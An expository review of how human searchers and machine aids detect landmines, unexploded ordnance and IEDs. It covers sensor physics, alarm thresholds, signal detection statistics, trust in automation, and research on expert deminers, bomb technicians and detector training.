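# Expert judgement and machine-aided analysis in the detection of explosive threats

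## What does searching for explosives involve, and what can machines add?

Explosive-threat detection means finding landmines, unexploded ordnance and improvised explosive devices (IEDs, bombs that are not standard factory-made munitions) before they hurt anyone. Soldiers do it on roads, deminers in fields, bomb technicians in streets and buildings, and screening officers at airports. Here, "searcher" means any of these people. Most searchers use instruments, many of which now come with software that sorts suspicious signals from harmless ones. Searchers still decide where to stop, what to dig up and what to leave alone.

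Landmines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest yearly total since 2020. Human Rights Watch attributes part of the toll to new use and production of antipersonnel mines (*Landmines*, 2026).

Researchers have seldom studied bomb technicians directly. Most of the evidence on how people and machines do this work together comes from mine clearance, airport screening and military decision-making in general. A result from one setting may not apply in another, because the jobs differ in how often a real device turns up and the consequences of a mistake.

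### Who searches, and what mistakes cost

Route clearance means checking a road before a convoy uses it. In the US Army, the searcher at the front drives a Husky, a one-person vehicle with a blast-deflecting hull and a radar array on its nose, while a second vehicle, the Buffalo, waits behind to dig up whatever looks suspicious. The Husky can reach 35 to 40 miles an hour but searches more slowly. *Slow is smooth, smooth is fast* (Higgins, 2017), an Army article, profiles Staff Sergeant Ronald Geer, who spent twelve months in front of convoys in Afghanistan and once found six IEDs in succession in a small area. Bombs hit his vehicle twice, and the larger blast left him with a small headache. The vehicles behind a Husky may have no such hull, so a missed bomb can do their crews far more harm. A false alarm stops the whole column on a road where somebody may have planted a bomb.

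Humanitarian deminers clear land so that people can live on it and farm it. Any mine they miss stays in ground that a family believes is safe. False alarms slow the work, because deminers must dig up every nail and shell fragment that sets off the detector as carefully as they would a mine, and there are a great many false alarms for each mine. Clearance teams worldwide covered 162.88 square kilometres of mined land in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). That is an average of roughly one mine per 1,400 square metres, but mines lie in clusters, so a team can spend a long time on ground that holds none.

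Explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) is the work of identifying explosive devices and making them safe. An EOD technician usually arrives after someone else has found an object, and must determine what it is and whether it is live. Mistaking a live device for a harmless object can kill the technician, while the opposite mistake can keep a street or a terminal empty for hours.

Airport screening differs from all of these in scale. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screened 480 million checked bags and 2.1 billion carry-on bags in 2025, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026). *Luggage screening standards* (2013), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a process for checked bags in which an officer looks at the image only after the scanner's algorithm has flagged something, and officers open the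 bag only if the image does not resolve the doubt. A single false alarm is much less serious than a miss, which could bring down an aircraft, but the disruption from false alarms adds up over hundreds of millions of bags. The TSA's detection standards therefore set both a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, according to HSToday's *GAO*, an article on a government audit.

### What the instruments respond to

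Each of the common field sensors responds to a physical property that bombs tend to have but many harmless things also have.

A metal detector sends a changing current through a coil, creating a magnetic field that induces small "eddy" currents in nearby metal. Those currents produce a signal in a receiving coil, which the operator hears as a tone. The method is old, cheap and still the main one in mine clearance, according to the *Guidebook on Detection Technologies and Systems for Humanitarian Demining* (2006) from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD). Nearly all mines contain metal, though some contain very little. The detector responds to any metal, so ground littered with scrap causes frequent false alarms. Some soils also produce a signal.

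Ground-penetrating radar sends radio waves into the soil. Part of the wave bounces back wherever the electrical properties of the material change, and the delay before it returns gives the depth of the change. Because the radar needs only this contrast, not metal, it can detect plastic-cased mines, but it also picks up roots, rocks and pockets of water. In *Detecting Improvised Explosive Devices*, Rosen describes tests by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, and notes that soil moisture can sharpen the contrast between object and ground but can also stop the waves from getting deep enough. Higher frequencies give a sharper picture but don't reach as deep.

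Infrared cameras detect differences in temperature. A buried object and the soil around it warm and cool at different rates, which can leave a warmer or cooler patch on the surface. The patch fades around dawn and dusk, when it reaches the same temperature as the ground around it.

The computed-tomography machines that check hold baggage at airports do not detect explosives either, according to the National Research Council's *Engineering Aviation Security Environments* (2013). They build an image, and software compares its contents with criteria for a threat.

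### From signal to alarm

A person or a machine has to turn these signals into a decision. In radar, software first removes noise caused by the electronics and the surroundings, then tries to filter out clutter, meaning real objects of no interest. It then scores each spot of ground by how much the remaining signal there resembles a target. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

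The scores of explosive devices and harmless objects overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. *A Spatial Display for Ground-Penetrating Radar Change Detection* (Quimby, 2013), an MIT thesis, gives the example of a system that compares the ground with an earlier scan and can register a one-centimetre change in height. Such a system may well find the disturbed earth over a buried object, but it will also react to tyre tracks, puddles and a dog's paw prints. Raising the threshold excludes the paw prints, but it also makes the system miss any object buried with enough care.

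A threshold determines which errors a system makes, but only a better sensor or scoring method can remove the overlap that causes them. Rosen compared images of the same kind of plastic-cased anti-tank mine from three experimental radars. In the first, the mine was a clear white ellipse. In the second, it was one white circle among many, and in the third, it was a few faint pixels. No choice of threshold would make detection from the second and third images as reliable as from the first.

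Where to put the threshold depends on how bad each error is. Suppose the chance that a given spot holds a device is *p*, a miss does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*. The expected harm is then *p* × *M* from staying silent and (1 − *p*) × *F* from sounding an alarm, so an alarm is the better choice whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss is 999 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is one in a thousand, and nearly all alarms close to it will be false. The TSA, for example, puts a high priority on detection and, as the National Research Council observes, has to accept a correspondingly high level of false alarms. The formula treats *F* as fixed, but a crew that has stopped for nothing many times may respond differently to the next alarm.

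### How much the machine decides

Forms of machine help differ in how much of the judgement the software makes before a person sees the result.

At the lowest level, the machine passes on a raw signal, such as the tone of a metal detector or a radar cross-section of the ground, and the searcher does all the interpreting. For example, a deminer sweeps a detector back and forth over a spot and uses the changing sound to build a mental map of what lies below.

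At the next level up, software highlights a region that deserves attention and leaves the decision to a person. Gopher, the experimental radar vehicle that Quimby studied, drives a route it has covered before and compares the new scan with the old one. When the difference passes a threshold, the vehicle stops and displays the radar data, and the operator judges whether the change matters.

A yes-or-no alarm goes further, because it reports a conclusion and may not show the basis for it. Many systems supply both the alarm and the raw signal. The Husky's operator watches the radar picture on a screen, hears a sound when the algorithm detects a target, and marks the spot with paint for an EOD team. The AN/PSS-14, a US Army handheld detector, produces an ordinary metal-detector tone and a separate sharp beep that sounds only when the metal and radar readings both look like a mine. GICHD describes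 the two sounds as distinct enough to hear at once. When the two signals conflict, the operator has to decide which to trust.

A predicted risk map is used before searchers arrive. Software uses past incidents, terrain and similar records to estimate how likely devices are in each stretch of road or square of land. A commander can use the map to decide where to send a search team, but it contains no reading from the soil in front of the searcher. How well such maps and alarms work in the field is a separate question; Rosen mentions that the Husky's false-alarm rate was higher in Afghanistan than in American tests.

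An outside analyst's report belongs in the same category as the risk map, although a person wrote it. An analyst at a headquarters may warn that a certain culvert is dangerous, based on aerial images, informants or a pattern of earlier attacks. For the searcher, this is much like a machine's alarm. Both are flags, warnings that arrive from elsewhere, and the evidence behind them may be out of date or unavailable. But an analyst can explain the reasoning if someone has time to ask, and can draw on facts that no sensor records. An algorithm usually comes with a count of hits and errors from testing, which few analysts have.

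### Counting the errors

Signal detection theory, the standard way of scoring such decisions, sorts every outcome into four categories. The table uses invented numbers for a detector that checks 1,000 places, 10 of which hold a device.

| | Device present | No device | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 9 (hits) | 99 (false alarms) | 108 |
| **No alarm** | 1 (miss) | 891 (correct rejections) | 892 |
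| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The probability of detection (PD) is the share of real devices found, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-alarm rate (FAR) is the number of false alarms per unit searched, here 99 per 1,000 places, though field testers more often give it per square metre or per kilometre. Prevalence is the share of places that contain a real device, here 1%. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms caused by real devices, here 9 out of 108, or about 8%.

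People easily confuse PD with positive predictive value, and the gap between 90% and 8% shows how much the difference matters. Positive predictive value depends on how common devices are in the place being searched, as well as on the detector. Suppose the same detector, which finds 90% of devices and sounds at one harmless place in ten, is used on a road where 100 of the 1,000 places hold a device. It now produces 90 hits and 90 false alarms, so half its alarms are real. Laboratory tests often make targets far more common than they are on any road. Half the scenes in Quimby's experiment contained an object, and he warned that for this reason his results could not be converted into false alarms per kilometre.

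A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how the probability of detection (PD) and the false-alarm rate change as the detector's threshold moves. A strict threshold produces few detections and few false alarms, and lowering it increases both. A better detector's curve rises more steeply at first because it finds more targets while false alarms are still few. Rosen plotted curves for two radars. At one false alarm per 1,000 square metres, one radar had found nearly all the targets and the other about 40%. A detection rate is therefore of little use without its false-alarm rate, since almost any detector can find nearly everything if its threshold is low enough.

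### Trust, compliance and reliance

A detector's curve describes the machine alone, but how the searcher responds to an alarm depends partly on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or a person will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it beyond its abilities, and those who trust it too little reject a machine that would have helped.

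Trust is an attitude, and people's behaviour doesn't always match it. A driver may trust an alarm but have no time to act on it, or may think it worthless but stop because orders require it. The paper *Trust Us* proposes a simple model of trust in AI in which people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive before they form an intention to depend on the system. Two searchers with the same opinion of a detector could therefore act differently because one is on foot and perceives a different level of risk.

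Lee and See use "reliance" for any kind of dependence on a machine. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, divides this behaviour into compliance and reliance, a distinction that suits searching well. Compliance is acting on an alarm, and reliance, in this narrower sense, is treating a place as safe because the system has given no alarm.

A person can show one without the other because an alarm and a silence have different chances of being wrong. In the table, an alarm is right 8% of the time, while a silence is right in 891 cases out of 892. A tired crew might start driving past the detector's alarms but still trust its silence. A deminer might instead dig at every tone but refuse to kneel on ground just because the detector stayed silent there, since it misses one device in ten. The silence is also weaker evidence than 891 out of 892 suggests, because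 990 of the 1,000 places were safe to begin with.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether compliance with an aid's alarms is separate from reliance on its silence, using 32 students and a task unrelated to explosives. The students steered a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read, and some had an aid with an audible alarm for when the gauge left its safe range. One group's aid never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of 40 failures. That group complied with every alarm but relied on the aid's silence in only 5% of the cases where it had missed a failure.

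False alarms, however, reduced reliance as well as compliance. Another group's aid caught every failure but also gave 32 false alarms. Those students agreed with only 35% of the false alarms. They also steered worse than students with a perfect aid, even while their aid was silent, which suggests that they were checking the gauge themselves although the aid had never missed a failure.

The experimenters told the students beforehand which kind of error their aid would make, and the screen showed after every trial whether the response was right. Searchers get much less information about their detector's errors. Digging at an alarm usually shows whether it was false, but a crew that drives past a device without setting it off may never learn that the detector missed it.

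## What do experienced searchers notice that others miss?

Soldiers who are good at spotting roadside bombs often cannot say how they do it. Jennifer Murphy, a psychologist at the US Army Research Institute, says they talk of a "spidey sense" (Leipold, 2009, *Study aims to identify IED detection experts*). Psychologists call this tacit knowledge, a skill that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. A soldier with a strong feeling about a culvert may be drawing on years of experience or may just be frightened, so only a test can establish whether such feelings are reliable.

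Whether the skill is innate or learned matters in practice to an army. If it is innate, commanders have to find the people who have it and put them at the front of the convoy. If it is learned, others could learn it too, provided someone can work out what it consists of. The best evidence that this is possible comes from mine clearance, where a psychologist analysed the technique of two experts and taught it to beginners.

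### Two experts with a metal detector

In the 1990s the US Army's main portable mine detector was the AN/PSS-12, a metal detector. Buyers had ordered 18,235 by March 1996, according to *Mine Detection*, a GAO audit for the US Congress. The detector worked very well on mines with plenty of metal, but in a 1991 Army test, soldiers found only 3% of the simulants of one small plastic-bodied mine, according to Staszewski's *Mine detection expertise and training based on expert skill* (2002).

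James Staszewski, a cognitive psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, had studied people with exceptional skill at memorising and mental arithmetic before the Army paired him with Floyd Rockwell, a Vietnam veteran who was clearing mines for a humanitarian group. Staszewski first tested whether Rockwell and one of his protégés were as good as people thought. Both men did well on all the mines in the test lanes at Fort A. P. Hill in Virginia, which included many types of anti-tank and anti-personnel mine, some with a lot of metal and some with little. *Information processing analysis of human land mine detection skill* (Staszewski, 1999) set out a first rough model of their method.

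Minkel's *Swept Up in Land Mines* describes how Staszewski filmed the two men on the training ground and recorded the detector head's position, its clicks and what the men said as they thought aloud. Army instructions recommended moving the head at three feet a second, but the experts moved it at about one foot a second and overlapped their sweeps.

Experienced searchers also worked differently once the detector had sounded, working out the shape of the area where it responded. Jayatilaka, Sengeh and colleagues describe the method in *PETALS*. The detector responds within a patch of ground above any buried piece of metal. The expert sweeps across this patch and remembers each point where the sound starts or stops. Enough of these "edge points" trace an outline, which the expert pictures and compares with outlines from past searches. The outline's size and shape depend on the object's depth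 and on the size and shape of its metal, so an expert can judge whether the object is likely to be a mine, where exactly it lies, and whether there is more than one.

A novice may treat each sound from a metal detector as a separate warning that metal is near, while an expert with the same detector combines a series of sounds, over many seconds, into a shape. This skill matters a great deal in ground full of scrap metal. Jayatilaka and colleagues cite a clearance group in Cambodia whose deminers dig up about a hundred harmless pieces of metal for every mine.

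### Teaching the technique to soldiers

Staszewski reasoned that if the experts' results came from experience rather than unusual talent, new operators who practised the same techniques should improve quickly. In autumn 1999 he tested this at Fort Leonard Wood with Alan Davison of the Army Research Laboratory. They used the model of the experts' skill to decide what to teach and in what order. Trainees practised on hockey pucks fitted with small metal parts that imitated the signals of low-metal mines, and got immediate feedback. A camera system tracked the detector head to show whether they had covered all the ground. The training aids cost less than $7,000 in total.

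The subjects were 20 combat engineers who had just finished the Army's standard training, including its lessons on the PSS-12. On a first test with simulated mines, their overall probability of detection (PD) was 0.57. Their PD was 0.91 for high-metal anti-tank targets and 0.74 for high-metal anti-personnel targets, but only 0.40 for low-metal targets and 0.16 for simulants of the mine with the least metal. The soldiers assigned to the new course did no better or worse on this test than the control group.

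After 12 to 15 hours of training and practice, the treated group's PD was 0.94. Staszewski reports the control group's result only as a ratio, with the treated soldiers' PD three times that of the controls overall and more than six times on the mine with the least metal. The sixfold difference is consistent with the controls' PD on that mine having stayed at about 0.16. The threefold difference is puzzling, because it puts the controls at about 0.31 overall, far below the 0.57 at which both groups started. It may cover only some of the targets. Even if the controls had stayed at 0.57, the training would have had a large effect.

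A second study retested some of the trained soldiers in body armour, with similar results. In a third, eight of them searched a gravel road at Aberdeen Proving Ground for real mines that could no longer detonate. Their combined PD was 0.97, none scored below 0.90, and they found every example of the mine that had been hardest to detect. The result shows that soldiers who had practised on hockey pucks could find real mines, though Staszewski gives no figure for untrained soldiers on that road.

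The design has other limits besides the small number of soldiers. The treated group received new techniques, many hours of practice and immediate feedback together, and Staszewski reports no group that spent the same time practising the old technique. He also reports detection rates without false-alarm rates, although his team had tools for scoring both, so some of the gain could in principle come from soldiers reporting targets on weaker evidence. Slower sweeps and better coverage more likely explain such a large gain on targets that the soldiers had hardly detected before, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm this.

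Shorter courses had smaller effects. At Fort Polk in August 2001, 11 non-commissioned officers had three to four hours of practice in heavy rain. They improved less, especially on the targets with the least metal. Two weeks later, instructors there gave engineers preparing for Kosovo only a 20 to 30 minute class and a few minutes' practice each. The engineers' detection rate rose from 17% to 75% on the mine with the least metal, and from 33% to 84% over all five types of target. There was no control group, and these soldiers walked the lanes once with the old technique and again with the new one, so some may have remembered where the targets were.

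In February 2002, the Army Engineer School's commanders approved replacing the old techniques with the new ones. Staszewski's tests did not show how long the improvement would last. Hancock (2006) studied that question for the detector's dual-sensor successor in *Decay in AN/PSS-14 Operator Skill at 30, 60, & 90 Days*.

### How much of the skill fits in a manual

The course shows that tacit skill can be described, although the person who has it cannot give the whole description unaided. Staszewski inferred Rockwell's method by comparing, second by second, what the experts said with what their hands and the detector were doing. His *Cognitive Models of Human Expertise and their Scientific and Practical Value* lists earlier work in which descriptions of expert skill helped others to learn it faster, including a 1987 study of people who tell the sex of day-old chicks.

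An instruction such as "one foot a second, with overlapping sweeps" is easy to put in a manual, but reading the outline of a buried object is harder to teach. The instructors of the short course at Fort Polk had no time to cover it in detail. Their soldiers' detection rates still rose steeply, so most of that gain probably came from the way they moved the detector. Pattern reading may matter more for telling mines from scrap, which detection rates do not measure. Minkel's 2006 article describes Staszewski as still trying to identify the small differences that let experts tell them apart.

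Jayatilaka and colleagues argue that novices struggle to read patterns because they have too much to do at once. A trainee has to control the height, speed and path of the detector head, listen to the sound, and remember a growing set of points on bare ground. The team first put a small screen on the detector that showed the points as the trainee marked them, but trainees found it one more thing to attend to. The next version showed the same information to the instructor, who could review several trainees' searches and correct each trainee right after the exercise.

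Two instructors then taught a basic course to 59 civilians, half of whom trained with this system. Nobody used it in the final exam. When trainees had to judge the number and positions of several mines lying close together, those who had trained with the system made errors 6% of the time, compared with 21% for the rest. This is stronger evidence on pattern reading than the Fort Polk results, because it compares two groups on the same exam and counts wrong judgements. However, the trainees worked in practice lanes and faced no danger.

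In earlier laboratory work, which Jayatilaka and colleagues also describe, novices who saw a picture of the edge points could judge quite accurately whether an object was a threat, even when another deminer had collected the points. So the hard part may be gathering the pattern and remembering it, more than interpreting it. Software can store the pattern, and robots can help gather it. By 2002 Herman Herman, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist, was field-testing an autonomous platform that used the experts' sweeping technique.

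### The "sixth sense" for roadside bombs

Researchers on roadside bombs had no proven expert like Rockwell to film. The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, the Pentagon body that counters such bombs, kept hearing about soldiers with a knack for finding them. It paid for a study, led by Murphy, of what these soldiers had in common. The study took 18 months and cost $5.4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Some troops have sixth sense for bombs*.

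Murphy's team first had to find out who was good at spotting explosive devices. Combat records were little help, as she explains in *Scientists Search for Soldiers' Sixth Sense*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA. The records rarely showed who saw a device first, and even when they did, they didn't show how many devices that person had driven past. The team therefore created five measures of its own. Participants looked for imitation bombs in photographs, in films, in a convoy video game and along an outdoor lane, and they rated one another.

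The researchers compared these scores with results from tests of vision, memory, intelligence, vigilance and personality, and with answers to background questions. About 300 troops went through a long pilot version. The rest took 14 tests over roughly eight hours. AFCEA puts the total at 700 people from the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps, while Leipold and the Los Angeles Times put it at 800.

A few people did exceptionally well. Murphy walked the wooded outdoor lane with participants, and these few immediately spotted some devices that she had trouble seeing even with the answer key. Some of the top scorers had never deployed. The top scorers were too few to analyse statistically, however, and Murphy saw only one such performance herself. Most people who did well had both ability and experience.

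According to Murphy, the signs of a good searcher included a background in hunting, a good memory, the ability to pay attention and a liking for puzzles. Personality mattered little. The Los Angeles Times reports that people who grew up in tough urban neighbourhoods, where it can be important to know which gang controls which block, were also good searchers. Young men from the suburbs who played a lot of video games seemed to have weaker depth perception and peripheral vision, even with 20/20 eyesight. Sergeant Major Todd Burnett, who had ridden in more than 1,000 convoys, thought gamers concentrated on the windscreen as if it were a monitor. He recalled that the best bomb-spotters he had seen were South Carolina National Guardsmen, nearly all from rural backgrounds that included hunting. His account fits the link with hunting, but it is one man's memory of one unit. Even a solid correlation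 would not show that hunting produces the skill, since people with sharp eyes and patience may be more likely to take up hunting.

In Leipold's account, people who drive the same road every day can see when something has appeared or disappeared since the day before. Murphy describes soldiers who recognise the tread marks of their own vehicles and can see where a different vehicle has left the road. Good route-clearance crews make such changes easier to see by removing rubbish and foliage from the roadside. The radar vehicle that Quimby studied detects changes in a similar way. A searcher who knows the road can also judge whether a change makes sense there.

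It is hard to say how much any of these signs predicts. Officials kept many of the findings classified and sent the results for peer review only to researchers with security clearance. The 2009 press accounts, which rest on interviews with people who ran or paid for the study, give no effect sizes, so a reader cannot tell whether hunters found twice as many bombs as other soldiers or only slightly more. AFCEA notes that the tests would need extensive checks before the services could use them to select people. Murphy also pointed out that researchers cannot put the fear of death into a participant, a limit that no further analysis could remove.

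### Reading the ground

Schweitzer and Davison (2014), in *Tracker Mindset for Explosive Device Emplacement Indicator Detection*, use Murphy's 2010 report on the study to describe how novices and experienced soldiers search a photograph differently. Novices went over the scene methodically, looking for individual signs of a bomb. Experienced soldiers first considered the whole scene tactically, then searched the places where a bomb was most likely. Schweitzer and Davison also cite a military study of trackers, in which novices tended to look down at the ground while experts spent more time looking along the trail and around it.

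Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of experience upon information-sampling and decision-making behaviour during risk assessment*, recorded the eye movements of military personnel as they judged the risk in photographs from patrol routes in Afghanistan. Experienced and novice personnel were equally likely to look at the features that indicated risk. The order in which people look may still differ, but in this task at least, novices seem able to look directly at a sign of risk without knowing how to interpret it.

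Ground sign is any visible trace, such as disturbed soil, that suggests someone has been at work in a place. Staszewski, Davison and colleagues (2008), in *Using Expert Knowledge to Identify Visual Cues for Landmine Detection*, tried to find out what experts see in it. They buried defused mines in bare and overgrown ground and photographed the surface for about a month. They showed the pictures to experts from related fields and asked them to describe any patterns that revealed the mines. The descriptions reduced to a small set of cues that were easy to explain to others, even though the skill, like skill with a metal detector, appears intuitive.

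Searchers can miss such cues while concentrating on an instrument. Schweitzer and Davison began their project after watching soldiers in training listen so hard to the sounds of the dual-sensor PSS-14 that they overlooked visible signs of digging, and sometimes the mine itself. The two researchers interviewed professional trackers and built a course of about eight hours over two days. It covered how the eye works, how the angle of light affects what it sees, and how to read spoor, the marks that people leave behind. Much of the practice took place on a sand volleyball court, where instructors acted out a short scene while the class was out of sight. The soldiers then had to work out from the marks what had happened.

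Twenty-eight soldiers took the course. Most were engineers, though only three were combat engineers, and 22 had never found an IED. Before and after the course, they took a written test, described photographs of marks on the ground, and interpreted scenes on the volleyball court. Their average score on the written test rose from 15.3 to 43.5 out of 92. The photograph score rose by 35% and the volleyball-court score by 28%.

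These gains are weak evidence that the soldiers would find more bombs. The study had no control group, and the soldiers saw the same photographs twice and very similar scenes on the court both times. Scorers counted correct observations, so a soldier who wrote more on the second day could gain points. Schweitzer and Davison acknowledge that people tend to do better on tests they have seen before, and that they never measured the detection of actual IEDs. They put more weight on the soldiers' comments, which suggested a new way of thinking about the search. Many of the soldiers also said two days was too short.

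A better-controlled experiment shows how misleading a gain between two tests can be. To identify the mental work behind spotting threats, another Army team, Zimmerman, Mueller and colleagues (2014), interviewed soldiers who had recently deployed, gave them computer exercises and rode along with police officers in Baltimore. They concluded in *Determining the Requisite Components of Visual Threat Detection to Improve Operational Performance* that a searcher has to keep monitoring a changing scene, decide which possible threats matter most, and reason about why a suspicious thing is there.

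The Threat Detection Skills Trainer, a computer course, grew out of this work. Soldiers click on photographs in which experienced colleagues have marked and explained possible threats, then search unmarked photographs themselves, some with a time limit. In later exercises, they reason about what they see. In *Improving Visual Threat Detection*, Zimmerman, Leins and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned soldiers to the trainer or an unrelated filler task. The researchers tested both groups beforehand and afterwards on searching for threats, noticing changes, understanding a situation and explaining possible threats.

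The soldiers who used the trainer found it valuable, but they did no better than those who did the filler task. Both groups improved on all four tasks, and some of the gains were fairly large. Zimmerman and colleagues think the most likely reason is practice on the tests. They caution that the experiment had low statistical power, so it could have missed a modest benefit, and that the tests resembled the trainer closely enough to have taught the control group something too. But without that control group, the same scores would have made the trainer seem effective. Schweitzer and Davison's tracking course was longer and more practical, and may well have taught more, but their design could not separate the effect of the course from that of taking the tests twice.

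## How reliable is expert judgement?

Staszewski put his two mine-clearance experts through test lanes before studying them, because a reputation for skill can be wrong. Few searchers take such a test, so their colleagues and commanders mostly have to judge them by years of service or a training certificate. Studies of bomb technicians, and of soldiers who had qualified on the Army's newer mine detector, suggest that both can be poor guides to skill.

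### Bomb technicians and the electronics of a bomb

The most direct evidence on bomb technicians comes from Edwin Bundy's *Decision-making and problem-solving in bomb disposal*. Bundy, a former US Army EOD technician who manages bomb-disposal technology programmes for the Department of Defense, collected data in early 2022 from current and former military and public-safety technicians from 17 countries. They had between one and 35 years of experience.

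Once they had been verified as technicians, the participants worked through 18 scenarios on a website. Each scenario showed two or three images of a circuit that might belong to an IED. Participants used checklists to identify the components, the hazards, and the type of device, meaning the general way it was meant to function. They could add answers they thought were missing, and Bundy asked them to explain their judgements of hazard and type in their own words. They also rated their confidence in each set of answers. Every component was visible, and any printed marking on it was clear in at least one image. Six specialists, five of them bomb technicians, vetted the material.

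In Bundy's dissertation, *Diagnostic reasoning approaches and success rates in bomb disposal*, participants' success rates averaged 20% for components, 16% for hazards and 51% for device type. They rated their confidence rather high. Technicians with long service did no better than newcomers, and neither the length of their initial training nor specialised training in IED electronics made a measurable difference. The only background factor with a statistically significant effect was the school where a technician had first trained, and it affected only the scores for device type.

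Bundy attributes the low scores to how participants reasoned. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking, which relies on mental shortcuts, from slow, deliberate analysis. Bundy classed over 90% of the participants' decision-making as pattern-matching, a form of intuitive thinking, and less than 6% as deliberate analysis. The dissertation gives the 90% as a share of participants, not of decisions, but pattern-matching dominated on either measure. Participants picked out a component they knew, presumably from training, based the rest of their analysis on it, and ignored other components, some of them more dangerous. Many also mistook an unfamiliar part for a familiar one that looked similar, even though its printed marking was legible. Scores were higher for circuits commonly taught in bomb-disposal courses, as one would expect if participants were relying on pattern-matching.

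At least one practitioner had noticed a similar habit. Standing Well Back's blog post *Bomb Technician Training And Psychology* describes technicians who "see what they expect to see" when they assess a device, without realising it. The blogger draws on some twenty years of watching training and operations, but admits to having no training in psychology.

### From photographs to a real device

It is hard to know how bad a score of 20% is, because Bundy's article does not explain whether participants had to identify every component in a circuit to succeed or earned credit for each one. Under the first rule, which is much stricter, a technician who failed might still have recognised most of the components. Device type is also easier to get right from a rough impression or a lucky guess, which may be why that score was so much higher.

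The finding that experience had no effect also needs careful interpretation. Nearly everyone scored low, so any advantage the veterans had would be hard to detect. The article does not report the number of participants, so a reader cannot tell how large a difference the study could have missed. Participants with a formal qualification in electronics also did no better than the rest. Studying electronics presumably helps at least a little in recognising electronic components, so perhaps too few participants had the qualification to show a difference, or the scoring was too strict to reveal one. Years of service are a crude measure of practice, because a technician can work for twenty years in a quiet district and meet very few real bombs.

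The website also left out much of what a technician would have at a real scene, such as witnesses and surroundings that can suggest what a device is for. A technician who cannot identify a part can keep a distance and treat the whole device as dangerous, so a wrong tick on a checklist would not always lead to a wrong action. However, participants could clearly see every component and were in no danger, which should have made the task easier than the real one.

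All the participants were volunteers, and Bundy expected them to be more interested in electronics than most technicians. If he is right, the average technician would score even lower. Self-selection might also have hidden a benefit of experience, for example if the newcomers who volunteered were unusually keen while the veterans were more typical.

Bundy warns against judging technicians' competence by the results. He tested one part of the job, and he regards technicians as experts with the tools used to defeat IEDs. He has not tested whether they interpret X-rays in the same way.

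Even so, mistakes in this part of the job can spread. Bomb data centres, which compile statistics on the devices in use, rely largely on reports from technicians. Bundy asks how accurate those statistics can be unless a forensic laboratory has examined the devices. A headquarters analyst who warns searchers about a certain kind of bomb may therefore be repeating a misidentification. Technicians in the United States also testify in court about how a device was built, and Bundy advises prosecutors not to let them go far beyond its basic functioning.

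### Certified but under-skilled

Bundy's participants may have had little training in the task he set them. By contrast, soldiers who qualified on the dual-sensor AN/PSS-14 took a 40-hour course in the task they would have to do, which included using the detector's radar to tell mines from scrap.

*Optimization of Army-Navy/Portable Special Search (AN/PSS)-14 Operator Training* (Schweitzer, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reports on a study that followed 18 soldiers, most of them from units about to deploy, through the course at Fort Leonard Wood. The researchers concluded that soldiers were passing without adequate skill, although they had assumed that the course worked and that their job was to make it more efficient.

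To qualify, a soldier had to find all the simulated mines in a lane, usually nine. Those who failed had a second chance on another lane. Six of the 18 soldiers missed at least one mine on the first attempt. The test set no limit on false alarms, and trainees talked openly about marking extra spots to pass. One passed after using 63 poker chips to mark nine mines. Instructors often stood several feet away and judged by eye whether a chip was close enough to count. In one filmed session, each judgement took about four seconds on average. In three cases, instructors scored a hit as a miss until the soldier protested. Some lanes were also harder than others, so soldiers with the same certificate could have different levels of skill.

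Soldiers had less practice than the length of the course implied. The median time spent searching lanes was 8.7 hours, while lunch, breaks and waiting took up more than 11 hours. Instructors spent only 15 to 20 minutes demonstrating how to work out the outline of a buried object, the technique Staszewski's experts relied on. Some of the assistants who coached the soldiers had qualified only a week earlier, and they gave contradictory advice.

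Over the week, the time the soldiers took to investigate a signal fell by 57%, but their confidence in their judgements did not rise. They rated each spot they marked from 1 (certainly scrap) to 5 (certainly a mine). Scrap scored about 3 throughout the course, and real targets scored higher. The soldiers could therefore tell the two apart to some extent from early on, but practice on this course did not make them better at it.

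### A month without practice

The Army had already seen problems in the field in 2003, when an assessment team in Afghanistan tested PSS-14 operators who had not used the detector for a month or more. Schweitzer and colleagues report that these operators found only 73.6% of the targets, but 98.6% after refresher training. Supervisors who didn't know the proper technique had not been able to tell that anything was wrong.

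Hancock then measured the loss in an experiment with young male volunteers from schools, colleges and National Guard units. They trained for four days and on the fifth searched a lane with nine simulated mines and 30 pieces of scrap. They searched the same lane again about 30, 60 or 90 days later.

| Gap after training | Volunteers | PD at end of training | PD at retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
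| 60 days | 19 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 90 days | 14 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The overall decline was much too large to be due to chance. However, the three groups' declines did not differ reliably, so the experiment does not show that detection keeps getting worse after the first month. Volunteers also had half an hour of refresher training before the retest, and the researchers corrected any mistakes in starting up the detector. A soldier who had to begin searching without that help might do worse.

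Hancock also found that volunteers could still sweep for mines but had become worse at locating an object from the pattern of sounds. They were hardly more likely than before to sweep past a mine without noticing it. Much more often, they noticed it but marked the wrong spot, an error that rose from 0.29 to 1.06 per person. At the retest, they found only about two-thirds of the most difficult targets.

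From the start, operators struggled to tell mines from scrap. At the end of training, the typical volunteer found nearly all the scrap in the lane but called about 80% of it a mine. In a lane with 30 pieces of scrap and nine real targets, that is roughly 23 false alarms. Hancock attributes this partly to a strong bias towards calling everything a mine. The Army's instructors also told soldiers to mark anything they were unsure of, which loses much of the radar's benefit.

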